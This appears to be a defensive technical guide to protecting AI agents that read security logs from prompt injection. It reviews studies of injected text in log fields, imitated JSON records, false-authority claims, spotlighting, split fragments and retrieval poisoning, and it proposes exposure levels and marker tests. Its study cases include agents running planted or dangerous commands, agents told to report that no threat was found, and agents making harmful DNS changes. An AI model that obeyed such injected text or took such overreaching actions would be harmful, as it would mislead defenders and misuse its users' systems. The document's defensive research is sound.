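Truncating a value can also hide the attack. An attacker who expects a limit can start a request with 200 harmless characters and put the database probe after them. Keeping both the beginning and the end of the value makes this harder. Recording the original length also helps, since a 6,000-character address is suspicious whatever it contains.

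Software must truncate a value before escaping it. If it escapes first and then cuts between a backslash and the quotation mark it escapes, the leftover backslash will escape the quotation mark that ends the value. The parser then reads whatever follows as part of the attacker's text, or rejects the record.

### Escaping for the enclosing format

In JSON, a backslash before a quotation mark keeps the parser from ending the value there. Other formats require different escapes, so a pipeline that puts values inside tags has to escape angle brackets. Escaping does little damage because software can reverse it exactly. However, a model may copy the backslashes into its report, and a search for that string will then find nothing.

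Correct escaping stops a parser from accepting a forged field, but it doesn't reliably stop a model. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on structured data such as emails and calendar events. One text field imitated a complete extra entry, with every quotation mark properly escaped. The models returned the attacker's false value in 31% to 43% of the JSON cases.

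The false entry misled GPT-5.2 in 39% of cases even when the attacker used dollar signs instead of quotation marks. Completeness mattered more than punctuation, since fragments succeeded in only 12% to 20% of cases. In a log, a complete false entry could make one request look like two, the second from an innocent address.

Choi and colleagues also tried stripping quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from the text fields. Attacks on JSON then succeeded 3% of the time or less, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses and file paths need those characters. Stripping would do more harm in a security log, where a stray quotation mark may be the only sign of an attempted SQL injection. More selective cleaning may do less harm. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which misleading telemetry led agents to compromise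 the systems they managed. Cleaning that took account of the telemetry's structure blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance.

The software can add a random suffix to every field name and leave the values unchanged. It renames `user_agent` to something like `user_agent_k4t9wz` for a single prompt and tells the model to trust only names with that suffix. In the JSON tests, this also cut the attack success rate to 3% or less, and accuracy fell by at most about seven points.

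The suffix was less effective in a complete agent running GPT-5.2, where it reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%. The attacks that still worked added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment, and the agent included it in the total. A model that counts failed logins could make the same mistake, so ordinary code should do the counting.

### Imitated JSON in a forensic investigation

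In a 2026 talk at the security conference Black Hat Asia, Nakajima tested text that imitated JSON boundaries on an agent that investigates computers after a suspected break-in. The agent used Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many machines, and received the results as JSON.

The attacker already had access to a Windows machine and created a scheduled task, a program that Windows starts at set times, with the injected text in its arguments. The text began with brackets and quotation marks that appeared to close the tool's result and open a new one. Next came an instruction, written as if by an administrator, for the agent to report that it had found no threat.

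Nakajima ran 50 trials for each combination of four models and four versions of the analyst's request, 800 trials in all. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Analyst's request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict JSON answer | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
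| Casual request | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

The slides give the failure rate for the strict request as about 0% for all models, but gpt-oss-120B failed in six of 50 trials (12%). Even zero failures in 50 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%.

The strict request asked for an answer in an exact JSON layout, but it also divided the investigation into two steps and named the signs of suspicious activity to look for. Those instructions may account for part of the improvement. The layout alone can't prevent a wrong verdict, because the true-or-false field for whether anything is suspicious always accepts "false". Nakajima doesn't report trials without the brackets, so it's unclear how much the imitated boundary added to the effect of the false claim of authority.

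### Labels in Pandey and Bhujang's tests

Delimiters mark where a value begins and ends, and labels give its field name and tier. Both preserve the evidence, but they lengthen the input and work only if the model uses them.

Pandey and Bhujang tested labelled fields on GPT-4o mini in May 2026. They combined four types of injected text, four defences and three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions. Each condition had 200 synthetic logs, of which 120 were malicious and contained injected text.

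The plain prompt listed the fields as names and values. The labelled version put each value inside a tag with the field's name and included a statement that field values were untrusted data. The other two defences each added one measure to the labelled version. One was a keyword filter that replaced suspicious phrases with a placeholder, and the other was constrained output, which limited the answer to fixed labels or prewritten sentences.

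The table gives the share of malicious logs for which the injection succeeded. In classification, it succeeded if the model labelled the log benign. In summarization, it succeeded if the summary left out the attack, accepted the injected instruction or wrongly concluded that the log was harmless. In recommendation, it succeeded if the model advised against acting.

| Task | Injected text | Plain prompt | Labels | Labels and keyword filter | Labels and constrained output |
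|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Direct command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classification | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Direct command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | Direct command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
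| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The remaining 12 conditions used plain English text behind a prefix that named an encoding. This text never succeeded, but it wasn't actually encoded, so the result is weak evidence about how well encoded instructions work. In the manual tests that *Unvalidated Trust* describes, a model often decoded a base64 sentence posed as a riddle, and sometimes went beyond decoding it.

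In classification, labels helped most against false claims of authority, cutting the attack success rate from 68% to 15%, but did almost nothing against imitated structure. Pandey and Bhujang also recommend escaping field contents, but none of their four defences included escaping. Their tags named the field but not its tier, so we can't tell from these figures whether a tier label would help.

The margin of error for the main figures is seven to nine percentage points, so the difference between 15% with labels and 22% with the keyword filter could be chance, but the rise to 33% with constrained output probably isn't. Pandey and Bhujang explain this rise by arguing that a model forced to choose between two answers defers more easily to the false authority. But their description of the defence lists three answers: benign, suspicious and malicious.

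The attack success rate, averaged over all tasks and types of text, fell from 26.6% with the plain prompt to 17.3% with labels, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with constrained output. Constrained output's lead over the filter comes from direct commands, which rarely worked anyway. For false authority and imitated structure alone, an average of 22.5% of attacks succeeded with the filter and 23.5% with constrained output. The filter also removes evidence, and an attacker can get around it by choosing other words.

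GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and results for one model can go out of date quickly. For example, Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier findings, and it predicted that direct commands would hide 92% of malicious logs from a plain prompt, but the real figure was zero. They also report no results by field.

### Spotlighting

Some teams also mark or re-encode the value itself. *RAISED* (2026) describes spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, as a family of techniques that transform untrusted text to help a model distinguish it from trusted instructions.

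The simplest version puts delimiters around the text and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. The second, datamarking, puts a marker between all the words. With the caret used in an example in *TopicAttack* (2025), the shopper's "blue mugs" would become `blue^mugs`. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in attacking an email assistant, replaced spaces with a random string and kept its exact delimiters secret, which made them harder to imitate. The third version converts the whole value to base64, so "blue mugs" becomes `Ymx1ZSBtdWdz`.

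*Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings* (Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) reports that base64 gave stronger protection than datamarking in tests on two 2024 models. When GPT-4o answered questions about tables, injected text succeeded in 36.8% of cases without a defence, 13.8% with datamarking and 1.4% with base64. But GPT-4o's score on mathematics questions in several languages dropped from 53.1% to 5.2% when the questions were in base64. A model that reads a log this badly could miss signs of an attack even if the log contains no injected instructions.

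The remedy was to ask the model each question three times, with the text in plain form, in base64 and in a simple letter-substitution cipher, and then combine the answers. Injections against GPT-4o succeeded in at most 1.5% of cases, and the mathematics score recovered to 52.0%. Making at least three model calls per question is expensive for a SOC that processes thousands of alerts.

Datamarking takes less computation, but it also alters the evidence. Spaces separate the arguments in a command line, so a model that sees carets in their place may misread the command or copy it incorrectly into a report.

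*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that no reversible marking can guarantee that a model will ignore the marked text. For any way a model might respond to the raw text, there is a possible model that responds the same way to the marked text. Whether spotlighting works therefore depends on the particular model, and only testing can show whether it does.

### Attackers who adapt

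Most tests of spotlighting use a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared such a set with attacks designed to beat the defence, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent performs simulated office tasks. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that revised its attempts using feedback succeeded more than 95% of the time. A contest with over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks.

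An outsider who sends text to a company's log normally can't see how the model responds, because its answer stays inside the SOC. But anyone who can buy or download the same product can test text on their own copy, then send only what worked.

The benefit of spotlighting is uneven even against attackers who don't adapt. *AgentShield* (2026) found inconsistent effects across models and one case where it raised the attack success rate. The table gives results from three other studies, all using the delimiter version. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) tested instructions that posed as important messages. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) tested text that imitates the professional wording of the surrounding document. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks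 that interfere with the task already in progress, many of them false claims.

| Study | Model | Success without spotlighting | Success with spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tool Result Parsing* | gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 23.3% |
| *Tool Result Parsing* | Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 13.2% |
| *Tool Result Parsing* | Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| Pai | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Pai | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 23.3% |
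| Pai | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.1% | 20.0% |
| Zhang, Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| Zhang, Bertran and colleagues | GLM-5 | 12.9% | 11.8% |
| Zhang, Bertran and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 | 17.4% | 17.5% |

In Pai's test on Claude Haiku 4.5, spotlighting reduced successful attacks from 13 to 6 in 90 trials, a difference that could be chance. Pai got better results by having a model paraphrase the document first, which reduced the attack success rate to between 3.3% and 10.0%. Paraphrasing is a poor fit for raw log fields because it changes the text the attacker sent, such as a database probe. It may still be useful for a long email if the original is available beside the paraphrase.

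### Newer models

Newer models often resist injected instructions better than the one Pandey and Bhujang tested. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of agents, attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 8.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injected text in documents that models use to write compliance records. Text meant to break the required format succeeded 46% of the time on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 5. Neither study repeats the log tests, so the size of the improvement on security logs is unknown.

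Rates also depend heavily on the attacks. On AgentDojo, Choi and colleagues found that an agent running GPT-5.2 without extra defences followed injected instructions 0.2% of the time. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which used other tasks and attacks, the same model failed about 65% of the time, GPT-5.4 about 58%, and Claude Opus 4.6 9.5% to 12.5%.

A low average failure rate can also mean many failures when there are many attempts, and an attacker can send thousands of web requests for almost nothing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a large public contest in which only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants still got it to perform 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once.

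False information can still mislead models that resist commands. The GPT-5.2 agent that followed 0.2% of injected instructions accepted false data in 49.1% of cases. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, false statements about the current situation succeeded 18.6% of the time on average without a defence and 18.9% with spotlighting. Spotlighting tells a model not to obey the marked text, but a statement such as "this scan is part of an approved test" isn't an instruction. The model needs a way to check the claim, such as the company's own list of approved tests.

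## Deciding which fields a model may read

Encoded text can still mislead a model, so a pipeline should also limit how much attacker text the model receives. Model exposure describes which field values go into a language model's input, in what form and amount. A team has to set model exposure separately for each use of a model. The same user agent may be safe to show to a model that labels alerts but dangerous for one that can change firewall settings.

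### Four levels of exposure

| Level | What the model receives | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Nothing, or a placeholder that stands for the value | Hide evidence in the field |
| Features | Numbers, true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed list | Pick a value whose features look harmless |
| Short excerpt | Up to 64 characters, encoded | Write about ten words |
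| Full text | The whole value up to the pipeline's length limit, encoded | Write as much as the limit allows |

A placeholder lets the analyst see a value that the model can't. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a model that has tools and handles untrusted text only as named variables whose contents it can't see. In a SOC, such a model could write that a request carried `user_agent_1`, and the program that displays the report would replace that name with the real string.

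At the second level, ordinary code computes features of the value, such as its length, its character types, how many other records contain it and whether it matches a known browser. The code can also name the detection rules that the value matched. Every feature must be a number or a choice from a list the team wrote, which are the types that Jacob and colleagues allow to pass between their two models. As with the country lookup, a feature such as "closest known browser" must never return the original string when nothing matches. Under the inheritance rule, features of an attacker-written value are attacker-influenced.

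At least one product, Elastic's AI Assistant for Security, already has settings of this kind. For each field in an event, customers can send the value as plain text, replace it with a placeholder or leave it out. The settings are meant to protect privacy, since the event may go to an outside company that runs the model, and settings chosen for privacy won't necessarily keep out text an attacker wrote. They might hide an employee's user name, which is personal data but can hold little text, and send the user agent, which reveals little about anyone but has room for a long instruction.

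### One alert at each level

In this invented alert, a firewall has blocked a request for a website's home page. The address, time, path and status code are unremarkable. The user agent is 240 characters long. The first 111 are an ordinary Chrome string, and the rest is a shell command that would make a vulnerable server download a program from the attacker's machine.

| Level | What the model receives for the user agent | What it can report | Evidence it lacks |
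|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Nothing | A blocked request for the home page | The whole attack |
| Features | 240 characters, matches no known browser, contains a web address | A suspicious header | What the command does and where the download comes from |
| Short excerpt | `Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) AppleWebKit/537.36 (KH` | A blocked request from an ordinary browser | The whole attack |
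| Full text | All 240 characters | An attempt to make the server download a program | None |

The user agent was the only proof of the attack, so a model that didn't receive it would describe a harmless visit. In the Cloudflare demonstration, only the user agent was hostile as well. Withholding that field would have kept the instruction from the agent, but the agent's summary would have missed the attempt. If a rule fired because of a field the model can't see, the program that displays the summary should therefore show the analyst that field's text.

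In this case, the excerpt is worse than the features because it contains only the ordinary browser string, which makes the request look more innocent than it would with no user agent. Sending the features with the excerpt would help, since a length of 240 shows that most of the value is missing. Software can also take the excerpt from around the characters that matched the rule instead of from the start, but an attacker who knows this can put ten words next to the part that will match.

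The features don't include the address of the attacker's download server, which an analyst would want to search for in other logs. Software can extract the address into a separate field. If it is an IP address, the model can read it in full. A domain name can contain a phrase, so it is still classified as attacker-written.

### Assigning the levels

A model can read system-generated values in full, along with attacker-influenced values that are too short or restricted to hold a sentence, such as source addresses, status codes and 15-character machine names. Attacker-influenced values with room for a sentence need the same limits as attacker-written text. For example, a mail server's verdict can include a domain that the sender registered. How strict those limits are depends on the model's task and on what the model can do.

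| Task | What the model can do | Highest level for attacker-written text | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one suspicious value | Write an answer for one analyst | Full text | The text is what the analyst is asking about |
| Label alerts | Choose from a fixed list | Short excerpt | The label can't close an alert by itself |
| Summarise an incident | Write text that people and programs will copy | Features | A false statement can spread |
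| Investigate | Search the logs | Features | Injected text could steer the search |
| Respond with an easily reversed action | Block an address for an hour, for example | Features | A false feature does limited damage |
| Respond with any other action | Change DNS records, for example | Withheld | Even a false number could do lasting damage |

The model is given less text when it writes summaries than when it assigns labels, because injected text misled it more often during summarization in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. Analysts still need the omitted text, so the display program adds it after the model has finished.

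When one model reads full text and another can act, the first should pass the second only answers to fixed questions, such as whether the value contains a command, and not its own prose. The design by Jacob and colleagues uses fixed questions in this way.

Pandey and Bhujang also recommend making the model cite the specific fields that support any verdict that activity is harmless. Code can then look up the tiers of those fields and reject a verdict based on a user agent. This catches only some errors, because a model can cite the status code when its verdict depended on the user agent.

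### LogJack

LogJack, Shah's test of debugging assistants that read cloud logs, shows how much depends on what an agent is allowed to do. In April 2026, the test ran each of the 32 attack texts five times on each of the eight models, for 160 trials per model. One prompt allowed the model to run commands to investigate and fix problems. A second told it to report its findings without carrying out any fixes. The test program intercepted every command, so none ran.

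The second and third columns below count trials in which the first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The last two columns count any dangerous command under the first prompt, including in 50 trials per model on logs with no attack text.

| Model | Planted command, may fix | Planted command, report only | Any dangerous command, attack logs | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
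|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The instruction to report worked for nearly every model, but it left the tools in place, and Llama kept using them in 30% of trials. Removing the tools is more dependable. As Shah points out, an attacker can't use an agent that only reads logs to run code or gain permissions, whatever the logs contain, though the agent can still write a false report.

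Sonnet never ran the planted command and recognised an injection in 71.9% of trials. It still issued a dangerous command of its own in 19.4%, compared with none on harmless logs, so the attack text probably affected what it did. Opus issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of trials, but it did so about as often on harmless logs, so the attacks may have had little to do with it. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns, which may have misclassified some of them.

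Scanning log text for injections would not have replaced these limits. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 texts, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Both detected the same texts when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log format.

### Two results for Claude Sonnet 4.6

LogJack's 0% attack success rate against Sonnet seems to contradict the 90% that SC Media reports for Tenet Security's attack on Claude Code running the same model. Chance doesn't explain the difference. With no successes in 160 trials, the upper limit of LogJack's 95% confidence interval is 2.3%. If Tenet made ten attempts and nine succeeded, the true rate would still probably be above 50%.

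Part of the gap may come from what each test counted as a success. LogJack's 0% is for one exact command, whereas Tenet's attack succeeded if the agent made a harmful change to the site's DNS settings. But LogJack's broader count of dangerous commands is still only 19.4%.

The wording may matter more. Shah wrote the 32 texts by hand and didn't revise them for each model. Tenet used one AI agent to develop an attack on another. According to SecurityWeek, each refusal by the target revealed wording it would accept. Tenet doesn't say whether it prepared the Cloudflare text this way. Many of Shah's texts imitated repair procedures and Sonnet resisted those too, so disguising the text as routine information doesn't fully explain the result.

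The agents also differed. Shah's was a simple test program with five tools, while Claude Code is a full product with its own instructions, and in Tenet's scenario the user had asked it to review and fix errors. Neither test isolated any of these factors, so the cause remains unknown. A team therefore shouldn't give an agent more attacker text because its model did well on a benchmark. The amount should depend on the damage the agent could do if an injection worked.

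### A text budget for the whole prompt

Even short excerpts add up quickly. Suppose a model receives 64-character excerpts from three fields in each of 50 records:

64 × 3 × 50 = 9,600 characters

That is about 1,600 words, and one attacker could write all of them. An attacker can also split instructions between fields of a single record, as LevelBlue's failed-logon demonstration did with the user name and the domain.

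In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (2026), Karanjai, Lu and colleagues tested three production models on LogInject, a July 2026 benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained attack text. The attacks tried to hide activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without defences, they succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% on the most vulnerable model. When the researchers split the text across several entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would miss it, the success rate was 76.4%. When they used input filtering, a stronger prompt and output checks together, 8.4% of attacks succeeded.

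Splitting doesn't always work so well. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested agents that used email, GitHub and Slack. They divided each instruction into two incomplete fragments and added a cue telling the agent to combine them. Fixed fragments succeeded only 5.1% of the time. After an automated search tailored the wording to the target, the rate rose to 61.4% with 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 English words) of filler text around the fragments.

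On the four models that Lee and colleagues tested without filler, the fragments never succeeded without it and succeeded 75.3% of the time with 8,000 tokens of it. Across all seven models, the success rate with 2,000 tokens of filler was 54.1%. Those 2,000 tokens are about 1,500 words, close to what the three short fields above can hold over 50 records. A smaller total would leave an attacker less room for filler, but the ordinary records in a prompt might serve the same purpose. The study didn't test whether they do.

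Lee and colleagues also put the two fragments in separate tool results, as might happen when an agent runs several searches. The success rate was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler and 47.6% with 16,000. With 16,000 tokens, the rate ranged from 0% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 96.3% on Ministral 3 14B. Each attempt to find effective wording took up to 129 runs of the target agent, and an outsider could do those runs only on their own copy of the agent.

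A team can respond by limiting the total amount of attacker-written text in the prompt. With a limit of 600 characters, the 50 records could contribute nine 64-character excerpts, and the model would receive the remaining values as features. The software should include each distinct value only once, with a count of the records that contain it. A user agent shared by all 50 requests would then take up one excerpt instead of 50.

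An attacker can try to use up the excerpt budget by sending many requests with different harmless text, so that the revealing value doesn't get an excerpt. The software should start with the values that triggered the alert and limit how much of the budget any one source address can use. An attacker with many addresses can partly get around this limit. The model's input should also include the number of values that appear only as features, so that nobody mistakes the excerpts for the whole case.

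None of these studies tested a total limit on attacker text, so 600 characters is only a starting point. That limit leaves little room for long imitations of log entries, but a short injection would still fit in a single excerpt.

### Which records the model receives

Field settings affect only the records that reach the model. Many log assistants fetch only the records that best match the analyst's question and put those in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested an assistant of this kind in 2,250 runs with five small open-weight models. The analyst asked about login anomalies and directory traversal, an attack that requests files outside a website's folders. The attack used text in a user agent to try to make the summary send readers to the attacker's email address.

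The attack succeeded in 362 runs (16.1%), but the rate depended heavily on the number of logs and on how the attacker planted the text. Each cell in the table covers 250 runs.

| Logs in the collection | One planted record | Several planted records | One record worded like a security event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0%, always fetched | 14.0% | 0%, never fetched |
| 100 | 0%, never fetched | 1.2% | 0%, always fetched |

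Two of the four zeros occurred because the assistant never fetched the planted record, so the models had no chance to follow or resist the instruction, or to report whatever else the record showed. In the other two, the record reached the model every time and the attack still failed. Emerging Evaluations Project suggests that a larger batch dilutes the planted text, but warns against relying on volume as a defence.

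A team that tested its assistant only on batches of 100 logs could conclude that it was safe, but the assistant might fail when an analyst narrowed a search to the ten requests from one address, which is a normal step in an investigation. Small organisations and quiet periods also produce small batches. The five models tested had at most about nine billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Even among these, average success ranged from 2.4% on Phi-3 Mini to 26.4% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

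Selecting records by text similarity gives attackers some control over the selection, because they can fill a user agent with words an analyst is likely to use. Software can instead select records by time, account, source address or the rule that fired. An attacker can influence some of these values, but can't get a record selected just by writing the right words in it. A team that also wants similarity search can leave attacker-written fields out of the text that the search compares.

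The two controls work together. Under the table of exposure levels, a summary task receives only features of the user agent, so the planted instruction would have stayed out of the prompt no matter how many records the assistant fetched.

### An agent's own searches

An agent that can search the logs can undo all of these settings. Suppose the first prompt withholds the user-agent field but includes the record's identifier. If the agent looks up the identifier, the log store returns the raw record, including the full user-agent field. This can happen without an attack, because looking up a record is a sensible way to investigate.

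The restriction therefore has to apply to the data the agent's tools can reach, not just to the first prompt. Elastic's *Compare Agent Builder and AI Assistant* lists data anonymisation as available in the assistant but not yet in Agent Builder, the company's tool for creating custom agents. A team that switched to Agent Builder could lose its field settings. In Agent Builder, the permissions of the user or API key determine what an agent's tools can read, and Elastic advises limiting those permissions to the data needed. Some tools can call any supported database function that the permissions allow.

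One solution is to keep a second copy of the logs in which software has already applied the exposure levels. The agent gets its own key that grants access only to that copy, because with an analyst's permissions it would see everything the analyst can. Rules and analysts continue to use the raw records. The second copy must also leave out combined messages and alert titles that repeat a withheld value.

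Agents that write code also need limits on which fields they read. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a tool in which a model receives the analyst's question and examples of the different line layouts in a log, then writes a program that scans the whole log. On complex questions, these programs substantially outperformed scripts that analysts wrote by hand, which suggests that a model often doesn't need to read most of the log. But the examples can contain attacker text, and an attacker could try to send a request unusual enough that its log line is chosen as an example. Replacing the values in the examples with their types would remove the attacker's text while preserving the layout.

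The program's output also needs checking if it goes back to a model. A count of failed logins is safe to return, but a list of the ten most common user agents is attacker-written text. Software between the program and the model should let numbers through and apply the exposure levels to every string, treating any string of unknown origin as attacker-written.

The text budget should cover the whole investigation, because an agent keeps earlier search results in its context. Twenty searches that return 600 characters each would add 12,000 characters, more than the total for the 50 records above. Once the agent has used up the budget, later searches should return only features.

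Sometimes the agent will need to know what a withheld value contains. It can send the record's identifier to a separate model with no tools, which reads the full text and answers fixed questions about it. If those answers aren't enough, the agent can put a placeholder in its report and leave the analyst to read the original.

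## Testing the classification and keeping it current

Engineers usually fill in a tier table from documentation, which can be wrong. Neaves found documentation that limited Windows user names to 20 characters, but Windows logged a failed logon with a 120-character name. In a marker test, a team checks the table against what the systems do by sending harmless, recognisable text through every field an outsider can reach and looking for where it comes out.

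### The marker test

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind, used to protect agents that diagnose faults in running software. One program recorded the requests that a visitor's browser made to a web application. A second program repeated them with a marker in the parameters, cookies and headers, and requested pages that didn't exist. The researchers then searched all the application's telemetry for the marker, including versions that were encoded in base64 or capitalized differently.

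For a log schema, the procedure has six steps:

1. List the ways in for the assumed attacker, such as web requests, DNS lookups, emails, failed logons and connections to the guest network.
2. Give each field its own marker, and note when and where you send it.
3. Send the markers through test systems that run the same software versions and settings as the real ones. Include requests that fail, because applications often log more of the visitor's input when something goes wrong.
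4. Search for each marker in the raw logs, normalised fields, alerts, tickets, case notes and the exact text of the model's prompts.
5. Record each field where a marker arrives, how much of it arrives and in what form.
6. Compare the results with the table and correct the tiers.

Separate markers matter because one value can end up in many places. In their attack tests, Pasquini and colleagues put the same text in every field and often couldn't tell which request had produced which log entry.

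A marker can also measure where software cuts it. This one identifies its field with the first four characters:

```
zq07-0010-0015-0020-0025-0030-
```

Each number gives the length of the marker up to and including the hyphen after it. If the SIEM stores `zq07-0010-0015-00`, something cut the value at 17 characters.

The search for the marker also has to cover encoded forms, such as the hexadecimal that the Linux audit log uses. Base64 converts three bytes at a time, so a marker inside a longer value can be encoded in three ways, depending on where it starts. A second round should add spaces, quotation marks and line breaks to the marker, since the plain one tests only whether letters, digits and hyphens get through.

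Some fields, such as a source port, can't hold a text marker, so the team can pick an unusual number and look for that instead. For a field in the system-generated tier, the team can try to supply the value, for example by sending an event that already contains a false arrival time. The receiving system should overwrite the false time.

Summaries written by a model need a different kind of marker, because the model may drop a meaningless code but repeat a plausible statement, as with the payroll file name. The team could name an attachment after an invented office in Lisbon and check whether the summary mentions Lisbon.

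### A table with one wrong tier

These invented results come from a company that sent five probes through its test systems.

| Field in the SIEM | What the team sent | What arrived | Tier in the table | Tier after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User agent | Marker in a web request | First 1,024 characters, unchanged | Attacker-written | Attacker-written |
| DNS query name | Marker in a lookup | 253 characters, in lower case | Attacker-written | Attacker-written |
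| Hostname | Marker as the name of a laptop joining the guest network | First 100 characters, unchanged | Attacker-influenced | Attacker-written |
| Client address | Marker in an X-Forwarded-For header | Nothing | Attacker-influenced | Attacker-influenced |
| Arrival time | False time in a log event | The collector's own time | System-generated | System-generated |

The engineers had put the hostname in the middle tier because the company's own computers have names of at most 15 characters. They didn't know the server that assigns network addresses filled the same field with whatever name a visitor's device reported. A visitor could therefore put roughly 16 words in it.

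Correcting that entry also changes others. An alert title that contains the hostname is now attacker-written under the inheritance rule, and a model that summarises incidents may no longer read the name in full. If analysts need company computer names in those summaries, normalisation can put visitors' device names in a separate field.

The missing marker is weaker evidence than the ones that arrived, because its request may not have caused a log entry. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, the number of log entries containing the injected text, as a share of requests sent, was 75.3% for a social network, 21.8% for a hotel booking site and 5.5% for an online shop. Yet the shop had the most kinds of log entry, which took 132 patterns to recognise, compared with 84 for the social network and 12 for the hotel site. The team should confirm that the SIEM received a record of the request before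 counting a missing marker as a pass.

Pasquini and colleagues used the patterns to replace visitors' text with placeholders before the agent read it, and none of their attacks then succeeded. But the attacks used the same two programs that had found the fields, so the test couldn't reveal fields that the programs had missed. Defenders have the source code and configuration, so they can add entry points that a program misses.

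The placeholders barely affected the agent's ordinary work. On 12 fault-finding tasks, each run three times, it succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the placeholders and 18 of 36 without them. Those tasks involved problems such as a wrong port setting, where visitors' text matters much less than in a security log.

### Whether the text changes what an agent does

A marker test shows that text arrives, but not whether it changes an agent's behaviour. Seymour, of Salesforce, presented a study of both at AI Village's poster session at DEF CON 34 on 7 August 2026. Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then tested whether text injected into each field reached the agents built on that SIEM and steered them.

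Pandey and Bhujang's tests are the closest published equivalent, but they report no results by field, so such results would be valuable. However, only the abstract of Seymour's poster appears to be public, and it gives no field list, success rates or model names. AI Village says in *Bruce Schneier's DEF CON 34 Fireside Chat is now available!* that its archive holds every conference poster whose authors gave permission.

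Manivannan and Alharthi propose three measures for tests that place instructions in object names and user agents. They haven't run these tests, but a team can use the measures to run its own version.

| Measure | Desired result | What the opposite result means |
|---|---|---|
| Does the injected text appear in the report? | Yes | The analyst can't see what the attacker sent |
| Does the model act on it? | No | The attacker can change the findings |
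| Does an unintended tool call follow? | No | The attacker can use the agent's permissions |

The test should check that attacker-controlled text appears in the report, because that text is evidence. Otherwise, a pipeline that deleted every user agent would pass the test while hiding attacks from analysts. The test should check the finished report, including any text that a display program adds, and reverse any escaping before looking for a match.

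To find out whether the model acted on the text, a team needs to run the same alert with an ordinary value in that field and compare the verdicts. Wilson's *The Weight of Evidence* describes a test at Microsoft that changed one piece of evidence per trial. Changing a single attacker-controlled field could change a triage agent's verdict, and the agent's reasoning still seemed sound. Reviewing explanations is therefore a poor substitute for comparing verdicts. Wilson recommends watching first for alerts that the agent closes silently, since someone will at least notice an unnecessary escalation.

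Both versions of the alert need several runs because a model's answers vary, and some models issue dangerous commands even on harmless logs, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in LogJack.

For the third measure, the test program should record every tool call and intercept those that would change anything. In a study in AI Village's *Poster Archive*, Yildirim and Kultekin tested attacks that spread from one agent to another through shared services such as Slack. They counted an attack as successful only if the second agent made an unintended tool call, which happened in 21 of 26 tests. This standard is clear for tool use, but it would miss a false incident report, which needs no tool call.

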